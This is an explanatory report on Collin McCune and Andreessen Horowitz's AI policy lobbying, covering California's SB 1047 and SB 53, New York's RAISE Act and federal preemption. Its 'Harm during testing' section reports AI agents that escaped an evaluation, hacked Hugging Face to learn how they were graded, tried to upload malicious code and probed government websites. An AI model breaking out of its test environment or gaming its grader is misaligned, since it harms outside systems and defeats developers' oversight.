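# Collin McCune and Andreessen Horowitz on AI Regulation

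## Collin McCune's job and the origin of the "Little Tech" agenda

Collin McCune is the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm known as a16z. A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies, and makes most of its profit from the few that grow very large. Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded the web browser company Netscape, started a16z with Ben Horowitz shortly after the 2008 financial crisis. McCune directs the firm's political and policy strategy, and since 2023 a growing part of that work has concerned artificial intelligence.

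McCune and his colleagues want the law to punish people who use AI to do harm, not regulate how AI models are built. They want Congress to set the rules for model development through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. They also argue that many safety rules protect the largest technology companies, because only they can afford to comply. Critics reply that a16z itself owns stakes in some very large companies, and that its proposals do little about the most serious risks.

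### From Capitol Hill to a16z

McCune spent about ten years as a congressional aide. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*, a page drawn from the firm's disclosure filings, lists his posts: the office of Representative Shuster from 2013 to 2014, the House Transportation Committee until 2018, the Rules Committee until 2019, and the Financial Services Committee until 2022. As policy director at Rules, he oversaw procedure for major bills headed to the House floor. At Financial Services he was deputy staff director and a senior adviser to Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who later chaired the committee. The firm's official biography, *Collin McCune*, credits him with work on the CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief package of 2020, and on bills covering stablecoins and digital asset trading.

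McCune joined Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm in early November 2022. According to a16z crypto's *Collin McCune*, his job was to work with both parties on legislation. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed almost immediately after he joined. In a December interview for *Unlike Washington, Andreessen Horowitz has a plan to push forward crypto legislation* (Schwartz, 2022), McCune called FTX a classic case of fraud, insisted that the technology hadn't failed, and described his own role as a bridge between the industry and Washington. The firm similarly argues that AI policy should target wrongdoers and leave the technology alone. The crypto team probably influenced this position, since Matt Perault, who leads a16z's AI policy work, has said he learned from that team how to separate good actors from bad ones.

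McCune now runs government affairs for the whole firm, which organises its policy staff by industry. Perault, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019, joined in November 2024. Kevin McKinley leads on state policy, and Jai Ramaswamy is chief legal and policy officer. Other colleagues cover crypto, defence procurement, health and financial technology. Several of the best-known statements of the firm's AI position come from people other than McCune. For example, Martin Casado, a general partner on the investing side, wrote its essay on basing AI policy on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what already exists.

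McCune's own importance lies more in his access. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) described a16z as "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considering moves on AI, with McCune as their sounding board. A longer version of the story, *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), cites a former White House official who believed the firm could veto almost any AI proposal. A White House spokesman answered that only President Trump has a veto, and McCune said that Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of Andreessen, has since retold the story and attributed the veto to McCune personally, although the former official attributed it to the firm.

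The most concrete episode in their account dates from late 2025, when Republicans were considering adding a block on state AI laws to a defence bill. A senior Republican aide told the reporters that McCune was the first person outside government to get a call. He backed the idea and helped coordinate between David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz, but the attempt failed. "First call" therefore seems an accurate description of McCune's access, though the evidence comes mostly from anonymous aides. The episode doesn't establish that he has a "veto", because a lobbyist may be able to stop proposals inside a friendly White House and still be unable to get one through Congress.

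Some of that network has also changed since February. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner who advised the White House on AI, left his post in June 2026, though Sacks said he would keep advising from outside. That month, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles among the people with influence over AI. Birnbaum and Seddiq had reported that Andreessen kept in touch with Wiles.

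### Five people in a garage

The term "Little Tech," under which McCune works, predates most of his AI team. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined it as technology startups, as distinct from the "Big Tech" incumbents, and wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech." They promised to support politicians who support startups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or positions on other issues. They also promised to work in good faith with politicians who were sympathetic but worried.

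Their central accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to govern them. They argue that every dominant company begins as a startup, fights its way up, and then blocks newcomers by helping to write laws they can't afford to obey. The result, they say, is a monopoly or cartel enforced by the government, followed by stagnation.

McCune credits the founders with the idea. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 a16z podcast episode with Perault and the host Erik Torenberg, he recalled that when he arrived, large, long-established organisations were already lobbying for technology in Washington and the state capitals, some of them well. Nobody spoke specifically for startups, whose interests sometimes differ from those of large companies. There was also a tactical reason to focus on startups, since they carry much less political baggage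 with both parties than big companies do.

He then summarized the agenda with a comparison, saying that a company of five people in a garage cannot comply with rules designed for a trillion-dollar company that has a thousand-person compliance team. Much of the cost of a legally required audit or impact assessment is the same for any company, so it takes up a far larger share of a small budget. Perault added that many companies in a16z's portfolio have no general counsel or head of policy, so they have nobody on staff to read a new state bill, let alone respond to it.

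Both men denied that the firm opposes all regulation. McCune said he couldn't think of one example across the portfolio where it had argued for no regulation. Perault said that because the firm's funds run for ten years, a market full of scams and public distrust would hurt its returns. McCune similarly tells lawmakers that a16z's interests match the country's because its startups will produce the jobs and the defence technology. He conceded that this sounds like a man promoting his own investments, and joked that half the offices he visits want him out.

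The comparison is sound as a point about compliance costs, but it leaves out most of the companies in between, many of which a16z has invested in. A rule that burdens a large a16z-backed company such as xAI does not necessarily burden a five-person startup. Birnbaum and Seddiq put the firm's assets at $90 billion in January 2026 and list holdings in OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX, xAI and Airbnb. They also cite PitchBook data showing that a16z has invested in ten of the fifteen most valuable venture-backed private companies.

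The comparison also fits some laws much better than others. Several state measures apply only to a "frontier developer", a company that trains the most capable models. The laws define the term by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue, and very few five-person companies could meet that definition. Lawmakers often tell Perault not to worry about a bill because it covers only three or five or seven companies. He answers that they are assuming only a handful of companies will ever build at the frontier, and that a16z wants startups to get there. His position is coherent, but it shifts the argument from today's small companies to the few that might become very large.

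### AI policy since 2023, as McCune tells it

McCune's account of AI regulation, given on the a16z podcast, begins in early 2023 and picks up that autumn with a series of Senate hearings. He said the heads of major AI companies testified that they wanted regulation and that the technology might be catastrophic. He caricatured the second message as advice to hug your family because everyone will be dead in five years. Congress "freaked out", which he considers understandable given who was speaking. In his account, this led to President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and then to a wave of state bills he considers bad and some federal bills he considers poorly thought out.

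He doesn't think a few hearings could have done this alone. He argued that the effective altruism community had already spent ten years and large sums persuading think tanks and nonprofits to fear AI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk.) He said this spending far exceeds the industry's own political spending and that a16z is "playing catch up", but he gave no figures for either side.

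Perault said that while Congress was holding hearings, a small group of companies negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the White House, and no startup took part. This pattern had begun by May 2023. Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023) records that the administration met that month with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet to discuss AI risk. Some in government and industry then proposed requiring developers to get a licence to build frontier models, under a regime like the one for nuclear energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, so at least part of the alarm began a few months earlier than McCune says.

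McCune likes to turn the nuclear comparison into an argument against creating a similar regulator for AI. By his count, the United States has opened two or three new nuclear plants in the fifty years since it created its present regulators. He said nobody intended that result, but setting up the agency caused it. Doing the same to AI, he argued, would make the country give up medical advances and lose to China. He was just as worried by proposals to ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (McCune and most others in this debate call them "open source".) Startups often build on such models because training their own costs too much.

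The two colleagues disagree about their opponents' motives. McCune said that groups with wealthy backers or small-donor mailing lists had "weaponized" consumer safety, and that Biden had given senior jobs to people who saw their task as going after private enterprise. Perault thought the same officials had acted in good faith. They believed that government had failed to act while social media grew, and they saw AI as a chance to do better. McCune's theory about the state bills is closer to Perault's view. He suspects that many legislators really want to settle old arguments about privacy, online content and algorithmic bias, and that they do so through AI bills because bills on those subjects aren't moving.

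McCune's account treats the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as the turning point. He said that policy was about safety "with a splash of innovation" before the plan, and about winning while keeping people safe after it. He put more weight on this change of tone than on any single instruction to an agency. That same summer, the Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. McCune blamed the defeat mainly on poor organisation among the moratorium's supporters, and a16z later helped fund a political committee, Leading the Future.

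Perault said in the same conversation that hardly anyone was still asking for licences, which may have been premature. In a later discussion, a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, he and McCune again listed licensing regimes among the most active debates.

### The meeting with Biden officials

McCune says he was in a meeting that has become a famous part of this history. On the podcast he called it "Marc and Ben's story" and vouched for everything they had said about it. By his account, very powerful people in the Biden administration believed that only two or three major companies would be able to compete in AI, so the government would have to lock those companies down until they were more or less an arm of the state.

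Andreessen gave the best-known version in December 2024 to the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. The outlet disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) quotes him recalling officials who foresaw "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government." The officials also told him flatly not to fund AI startups, according to his remarks in TechCrunch (2024).

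Horowitz had given a milder account that July. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile article, quotes at length from a podcast in which the founders named chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo among the officials they had met. There Horowitz said the White House thought only a few companies could field big models. Many people in 2024 predicted that few companies would be able to afford frontier models, but telling investors to stay away from startups, as in the other version, would be a policy rather than a prediction. An official may have made the prediction and a venture capitalist taken it as policy, though no public evidence shows that this happened.

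Independent evidence is thin. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that nobody knew how the others in the room would remember the conversation, and a public answer from Zients, Sullivan or Raimondo is hard to find. When Weiss put Andreessen's account to Altman, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard such a plan, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. But OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three winners under the plan, and Altman may not have been in the same meetings as Andreessen. McCune's account carries some weight because he was there, but he works for the two men whose story he is confirming. Sacks called the account true in March 2026, during the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, but he had no post under Biden.

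The Biden administration's public actions mostly suggest otherwise. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) commits the government to using antitrust law and competition policy in new industries. It followed a listening session that officials from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department attended. Perault himself dates the growing agreement on the value of open-weight models to the end of Biden's term as well as to Trump's. This doesn't rule out a blunt remark in private, but it makes a settled plan to reserve AI for three companies harder to believe.

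The firm's views predate the meeting. Andreessen published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, and a16z registered to lobby that same year. McCune claims only that the meeting, along with the administration's treatment of crypto, helped persuade the firm to build the policy team he now runs. His account is consistent with a16z's federal lobbying spending, which Birnbaum and Seddiq put at $3.53 million in 2025, twice the previous year's total.

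## Regulating use or regulating development: the dispute over state AI safety bills

McCune's team works from one principle, that governments should regulate the use of AI and not its development. Perault credits the principle to McCune, Ramaswamy and the founders. On the September 2025 a16z podcast, he complained that people ignore half of it and hear only "do not regulate."

### The case for punishing use

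The strongest version of the argument starts with the harms that existing law already covers. A company that deceives customers with AI breaks consumer protection law, an employer that discriminates with it breaks civil rights law, and committing a crime with it is still a crime. Perault says he has asked people what this approach would miss and has heard few clear answers. He would also strengthen the approach by giving enforcement agencies more capacity, training officials to recognise and prosecute harmful uses of AI, and stating in law that "the AI did it" is no defence.

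Perault used Colorado to illustrate the alternative. That state's AI law asks a company to decide whether its use of AI is high-risk and, if so, carry out impact assessments and sometimes audits for bias. A startup with no lawyer would struggle even to classify its use. In a 2025 special session, legislators considered a different bill that would simply have made it illegal to use AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination statute. Perault prefers this approach because it penalises discrimination directly, whereas an assessment may identify bias without removing it. When he made a similar point about audits in the firm's 2026 discussion, McCune replied on a16z's policy newsletter that such paperwork "probably doesn't keep people safe."

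This is a good argument about discrimination, where a victim can sue and a court can award damages, but it is weaker for harms too large to compensate. The Colorado case also suggests that the slogan is slightly inaccurate. Perault objects to Colorado's duties even though they attach to particular uses of AI, not to the training of models. He seems to object to any duty that applies before someone suffers harm, whether it falls on the builder or the user.

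### Open-weight models and children's bills

McCune defends open-weight models mostly by pointing to China. In September 2025 he said that state lawmakers were still considering bans, and he worried that federal export controls might accidentally have the same effect. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so banning its export is nearly the same as banning its publication. He agreed with the podcast's host that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had shown that containment is futile. He argued that if the United States locks down its models, other countries will build on Chinese ones and American influence will shrink.

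The point about markets is stronger than the point about containment. McCune also said that the Chinese military must not get very powerful American technology, but publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including that military. His two positions are consistent only if the published model adds little to what China can already build, which could vary by model. In any case, neither California's nor New York's frontier safety law bans publishing weights.

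In 2026 McCune said that people were using bills about children "almost as a shell" for bans that look harmless but would be very hard to implement. He named no bill, but Perault described some that combine a ban on soliciting minors for sex, which everyone supports, with a ban on under-18s using AI tools. Both men oppose banning under-18s from using AI tools, and McCune cited Alpha School, where pupils learn from an AI tutor alongside a teacher. He also said that children need "real rules and restrictions."

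Perault's example doesn't quite support McCune's charge, because a ban on children's access does concern children, though it may well be too broad. One of the laws California has passed since doesn't support the charge either. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 child online safety bills that month. One of them, SB 1119, requires companies offering companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child safety audits. Although a16z dislikes mandatory audits, these are plainly about children.

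### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the most demanding of the three main frontier safety bills. By June 2024 it covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The fullest statement of the firm's objections is a letter to Wiener from a16z (2024), which Ramaswamy signed that August. It lists the main duties in the bill as it then stood: a safety and security protocol, annual reviews, a third-party auditor, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a certification of its risks under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could seek a penalty of 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power, rising to 30% for repeat violations.

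Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, had argued publicly in June that the bill would make developers prove that nobody could misuse their models, and would hold them liable for misuse by strangers who had modified them (Midha, 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). He compared this to blaming a car maker for accidents in cars that drivers had altered, and wanted "zero liability at the model layer." The bill text in Ramaswamy's letter was less absolute. It required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and specified that this did not mean certainty.

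Midha also called compute thresholds a trap for startups, arguing that better algorithms would soon match today's largest models with far less computation. But a future model that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the operations would fall below the threshold, so the law would cover neither the model nor the startup that trained it. Cheaper computing, not better algorithms, brings more companies over a fixed threshold. Ramaswamy relied on that trend and noted that the computation used to train models was growing about fourfold a year.

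He added in his letter that existing law already criminalises bioweapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Legislators amended the bill again later that month and dropped the perjury penalty, so not every objection applies to the version Newsom vetoed. McCune appears to have made no public statement on SB 1047 in his own name.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of what Midha and Ramaswamy had attacked. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but separates developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a *large*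 frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

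Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The law does not require a licence and, as Sen. Scott Wiener's office stresses, creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

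McCune criticised this kind of law in the 2026 discussion. He said that congressional Democrats wanted an "SB 53 safety framework" in any federal bill. He admitted that disclosure rules and safety reports "all sound really good," but asked whether they keep people safe in practice. He said these requirements create a barrier because the companies with the most lawyers are the ones that can comply, but he did not cite a specific provision.

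The barrier is hard to find in the text, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must write a framework. His doubt about safety is fairer. Each company writes its own framework, and the statute sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by following a weak framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. The state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, so there is little public evidence on whether the approach works.

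a16z also has some grounds to fear that the law will expand. The legislature's findings say that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But the statute also tells the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, so that the "large" category keeps to well-resourced developers. It even provides for a plan for a public computing cluster, once the legislature funds it. Perault has praised the same idea as a way to lower costs for startups.

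### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. It applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

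Most of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, but it is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could include venture capital firms.

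| | SB 1047 (August 2024 text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100m; some fine-tuned versions | Developers training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500m revenue | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, outside audit, shutdown capability, sworn certification | Transparency and incident reports; published framework for large developers | Similar to SB 53, plus a state filing and fees for large developers |
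| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1m per violation, large developers only | $1m, then $3m, large developers only |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

In October 2025, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named a16z among the opponents trying to kill or weaken the bill. The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, objected that the original version imposed liability for other people's uses and relied on outdated compute thresholds, much as Midha had objected to SB 1047. McCune does not seem to have mentioned the RAISE Act by name, but in 2026 he cited the "very, very robust safety frameworks" of California and New York, along with chatbot bans for minors, as examples of the heavier state laws. The a16z-backed committee Leading the Future later campaigned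 against Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors.

### What two startups would have to do

Suppose five people fine-tune an open-weight model (train it a little further on their own data) to check medical bills, using 10^23 operations. If the original developer used 3×10^25, the total is less than a third of the threshold, so neither enacted law applies.

The question is harder with a larger base model, such as one the original developer trained using 2×10^26 operations. Both laws count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the adapted model is arguably a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and this startup contributed about one two-thousandth of it. The natural reading excludes the startup, which fits the California legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies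 behind the frontier. A cautious lawyer might still want clearer wording, but even if a court rejected that reading, the startup would owe the lighter set of duties and face none of the civil penalties in the table.

SB 1047 gave such a startup more reason to worry. The startup's 10^23 operations were only 1/300 of the number needed to create a newly covered model, but Ramaswamy argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Midha thought the *original* developer would be liable for what others did with the model. Midha's reading might have hurt small companies more, since a developer that is liable for other people's modifications has a good reason not to publish its weights.

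A startup that has raised $400 million, earns $20 million a year and trains its own model with 2×10^26 operations would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the basic transparency report is also required of developers below the revenue threshold. The startup must also report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, protect whistleblowers. It doesn't have to write a framework, summarise risk assessments or make New York's filing. A whistleblower could sue it, but the civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large developers.

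The sponsors' reply to a16z is therefore mostly right about the enacted laws. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the bill's provisions apply only to a few well-resourced companies. Wiener had made a similar argument about SB 1047's $100 million floor, but Ramaswamy called that floor "largely meaningless", saying that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more on training. The remaining objection is Perault's broader one, that a16z wants startups to reach the frontier themselves.

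That objection was strong against SB 1047, because a startup can spend $100 million of its investors' money before it earns anything. A revenue test mostly resolves it, because under both laws a well-funded startup can compete at the frontier and takes on the expensive duties only after it has become a big business.

### Harm during testing

The principle also assumes that a model does harm only when somebody uses it to. Several incidents that came to light in 2026 don't fit that assumption. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to learn how the evaluation graded them. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Lau and colleagues report that in September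 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models had also broken into or probed US and Australian government websites.

No customer was involved, and the public accounts describe no malicious user. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that a human who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. Ramaswamy's letter had cited the federal computer crime statute as proof that existing law was enough, but prosecutors generally have to show that a person meant to break in. a16z could answer that testing is a use and that the victims can sue the developer for negligence. That answer would be consistent with Perault's position but much harder to reconcile with Midha's "zero liability at the model layer."

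Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. SB 53 does this in part by requiring large developers to explain how they manage risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight. But the law was in force when the Hugging Face breach happened and didn't prevent it. The breach may not even have triggered a mandatory report. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. So the incidents are evidence against relying on use-based law alone, but they don't show that SB 53 is adequate.

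Perault anticipated some of this. When the podcast's host asked him in 2025 whether future breakthroughs could make use-based rules insufficient, he said it was conceivable, and that existing law is "a good place to start" and "probably not where we end." He still resisted preventive duties, comparing them to investigating people for crimes they might commit. The comparison is weak, because governments often impose preventive duties on companies without accusing them of anything. McCune's own model for federal AI law is financial services, where regulators such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise banks before they fail.

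Perault pointed to Casado's "marginal risk" standard for deciding when existing law is no longer enough, under which new policy should address the added risk. SB 53 contains a version of this idea, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could easily find without a model. In cybersecurity, the added risk now looks substantial by the firm's own account. In *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, which a16z published in November, Ezra and Zhang (2026) write that turning a software bug into a working attack became cheap in 2025 and 2026. They recommend products and policies that protect systems nobody can patch quickly, which is compatible with not regulating developers. But better defences at Hugging Face would not relieve OpenAI of responsibility for containing its own tests.

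Casado's standard also requires someone to measure the added risk, and the laboratories hold much of the evidence. The public learned of many of the 2026 incidents because the developers chose to disclose them. If a16z wants policy to be based on evidence, it has a reason to support at least some of the reporting duties that McCune criticises.

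## Federal preemption: who should write the rules for AI

In response to the state bills, McCune proposes that Congress govern how companies develop AI models and that states punish harmful conduct within their borders. He says nearly every large American industry except insurance works this way. In a16z's April 2026 discussion, he asked whether anyone would abolish the federal securities and banking regulators and let California set financial rules for the whole country.

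He has repeatedly denied wanting to preempt all state law. He said that states would still have plenty of authority over AI even if they never passed another bill, and that they are already using that authority. But the line he draws between federal and state authority has moved a little. On a16z's September 2025 podcast, he wanted the federal framework to cover models and "hopefully how the models can be used", which would extend into the area Perault reserves for the states.

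One argument for federal preemption is that fifty sets of rules burden startups most. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* describes a small company pulling engineers off its product to comply with each new state law. Perault recalled warning a portfolio company about a bill it hadn't been following, which would have more or less put the company out of business. By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year, though most bills never become law.

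The burden is real, but McCune's division would remove little of it. Small companies mostly build products on other people's models, so the state laws that affect them regulate how AI is used. Perault's example of an extreme bill came from Tennessee, where the first draft would have made it a class A felony to use AI for work that requires a professional licence. Legislators have since improved the bill, but under McCune's division Tennessee could still pass the original. The laws Congress would displace include the frontier safety laws, whose most expensive duties apply only to large companies.

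McCune also says it is his "firm belief" that the United States will lose the AI race to China without a federal standard, because it won't be able to create a national market. He offers no evidence that state laws have slowed American developers. The clearest slowdown of 2026 came from the companies. Lau and colleagues report that in September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress on safety grounds, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. A future state law could do more damage than the present ones, but that is a prediction.

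### The Action Plan and the moratorium

Preemption came first in the recommendations a16z sent to the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. In a summary titled *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that the federal government must lead in regulating a national market for models. They pointed out that no law dictates how to build a computer, though the law forbids using one to hurt somebody. They also proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups computing power, data and evaluation tools. The recommendations would have displaced state rules on models without naming any federal safety duty to replace them.

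Large companies wanted much the same thing. TechTarget quotes Google's submission, which asked the government to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development. Perault answers that a16z won't oppose a good policy just because big companies support it. That is reasonable, but it means Little Tech and Big Tech both support preemption.

McCune valued the finished plan, published in July 2025, mainly as a signal to Congress and to other governments. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* similarly concluded that the plan would have limited influence without legislation. Congress had just tried to legislate and failed.

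In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters then renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that don't single out AI. They also made it a condition of new federal broadband money, so a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. The Senate still voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill.

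McCune gave several reasons for the defeat. Opponents had convinced people that the moratorium would wipe out all state AI law, which he called a misreading. Republicans had put it in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate on a simple majority, so no Democrat was going to vote for it and one or two Republican defections could defeat it. Above all, he said, its supporters were badly organised. By April 2026 he was calling the moratorium "the right thing to do" and saying it had almost passed.

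The narrow margin explains why the moratorium was fragile, but not why nearly every Republican voted to remove it. Senators have little reason to defend a provision that is already lost, so the 99–1 vote may understate the moratorium's support. It could also mean that the moratorium had very little committed support.

The complaint about misreading is only partly right. States could have kept enforcing ordinary fraud and discrimination law against people who used AI, but not a fraud statute written specifically for AI. Perault said that a16z has no objection to such statutes, so McCune backed a measure that went further than his firm's principle.

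Bullock, who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the critics' most careful case. He objects that the moratorium would have removed almost all targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing." He compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also preempted state law to deregulate. That act covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and let states regulate matters such as airport zoning. Congress passed it after decades of experience with air travel. Bullock adds that a ban on state laws would give Congress less reason to write federal ones, because the industry would already have the preemption it now has to bargain for.

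Bullock also concedes much of McCune's case. He thinks frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, and that in an ideal world the federal government would be its main regulator. But he thinks Congress should preempt state rules only on matters it has decided how to regulate, in narrow categories and perhaps for two years at a time.

### The executive order and the Commerce Clause

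After the moratorium and the failed attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill, President Trump acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order could not itself cancel a state law, and it put no safety duties on developers.

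The task force's most likely legal argument was one that a16z had published three months earlier. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) start from the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that the clause also restrains the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, the Dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones, control commerce that takes place wholly elsewhere, or burden interstate commerce excessively. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that few AI bills discriminate against out-of-state businesses, so they rely on the other two limits.

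Courts judge a law's burden on interstate commerce by a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. The law fails if that burden is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits, not just slightly larger than them.

The main obstacle for a16z is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The majority reasoned that farmers could convert all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there, and could pass at least some of the cost to consumers.

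Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have none of these ways out:

- Someone in Washington State who publishes an open-weight model cannot stop a stranger from deploying it in New York.
- A safety protocol describes the whole model, so a developer can't write one for New York alone.
- A company that gives its product away has no price to raise.

They also say residents gain little from laws such as New York's RAISE Act, because these laws require procedures without prohibiting any harmful use.

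Bullock (2025) answered them in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, when a draft of the order leaked in November 2025. He predicted that the best-known state frontier safety laws would probably survive. He reads *Ross* as confining the doctrine mostly to laws that deliberately favour local businesses. *Pike* itself concerned an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, and the Court distinguished that rule from safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to decide that it does little for safety, though New York's legislature had decided the opposite.

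Bullock is a little unfair when he says that proponents tend to ignore the *Ross* majority, because Perault and Ramaswamy discuss it at length and note that six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. But his argument is stronger on the laws now in force. The a16z essay assessed the RAISE Act before New York adopted its $500 million revenue test, which exempts the small developers in Perault and Ramaswamy's examples from the most expensive duties. The Court upheld the pork law despite a price increase that the dissenters put at 9.2%. Writing a safety framework is unlikely to be comparably expensive for a company large enough to meet the revenue test.

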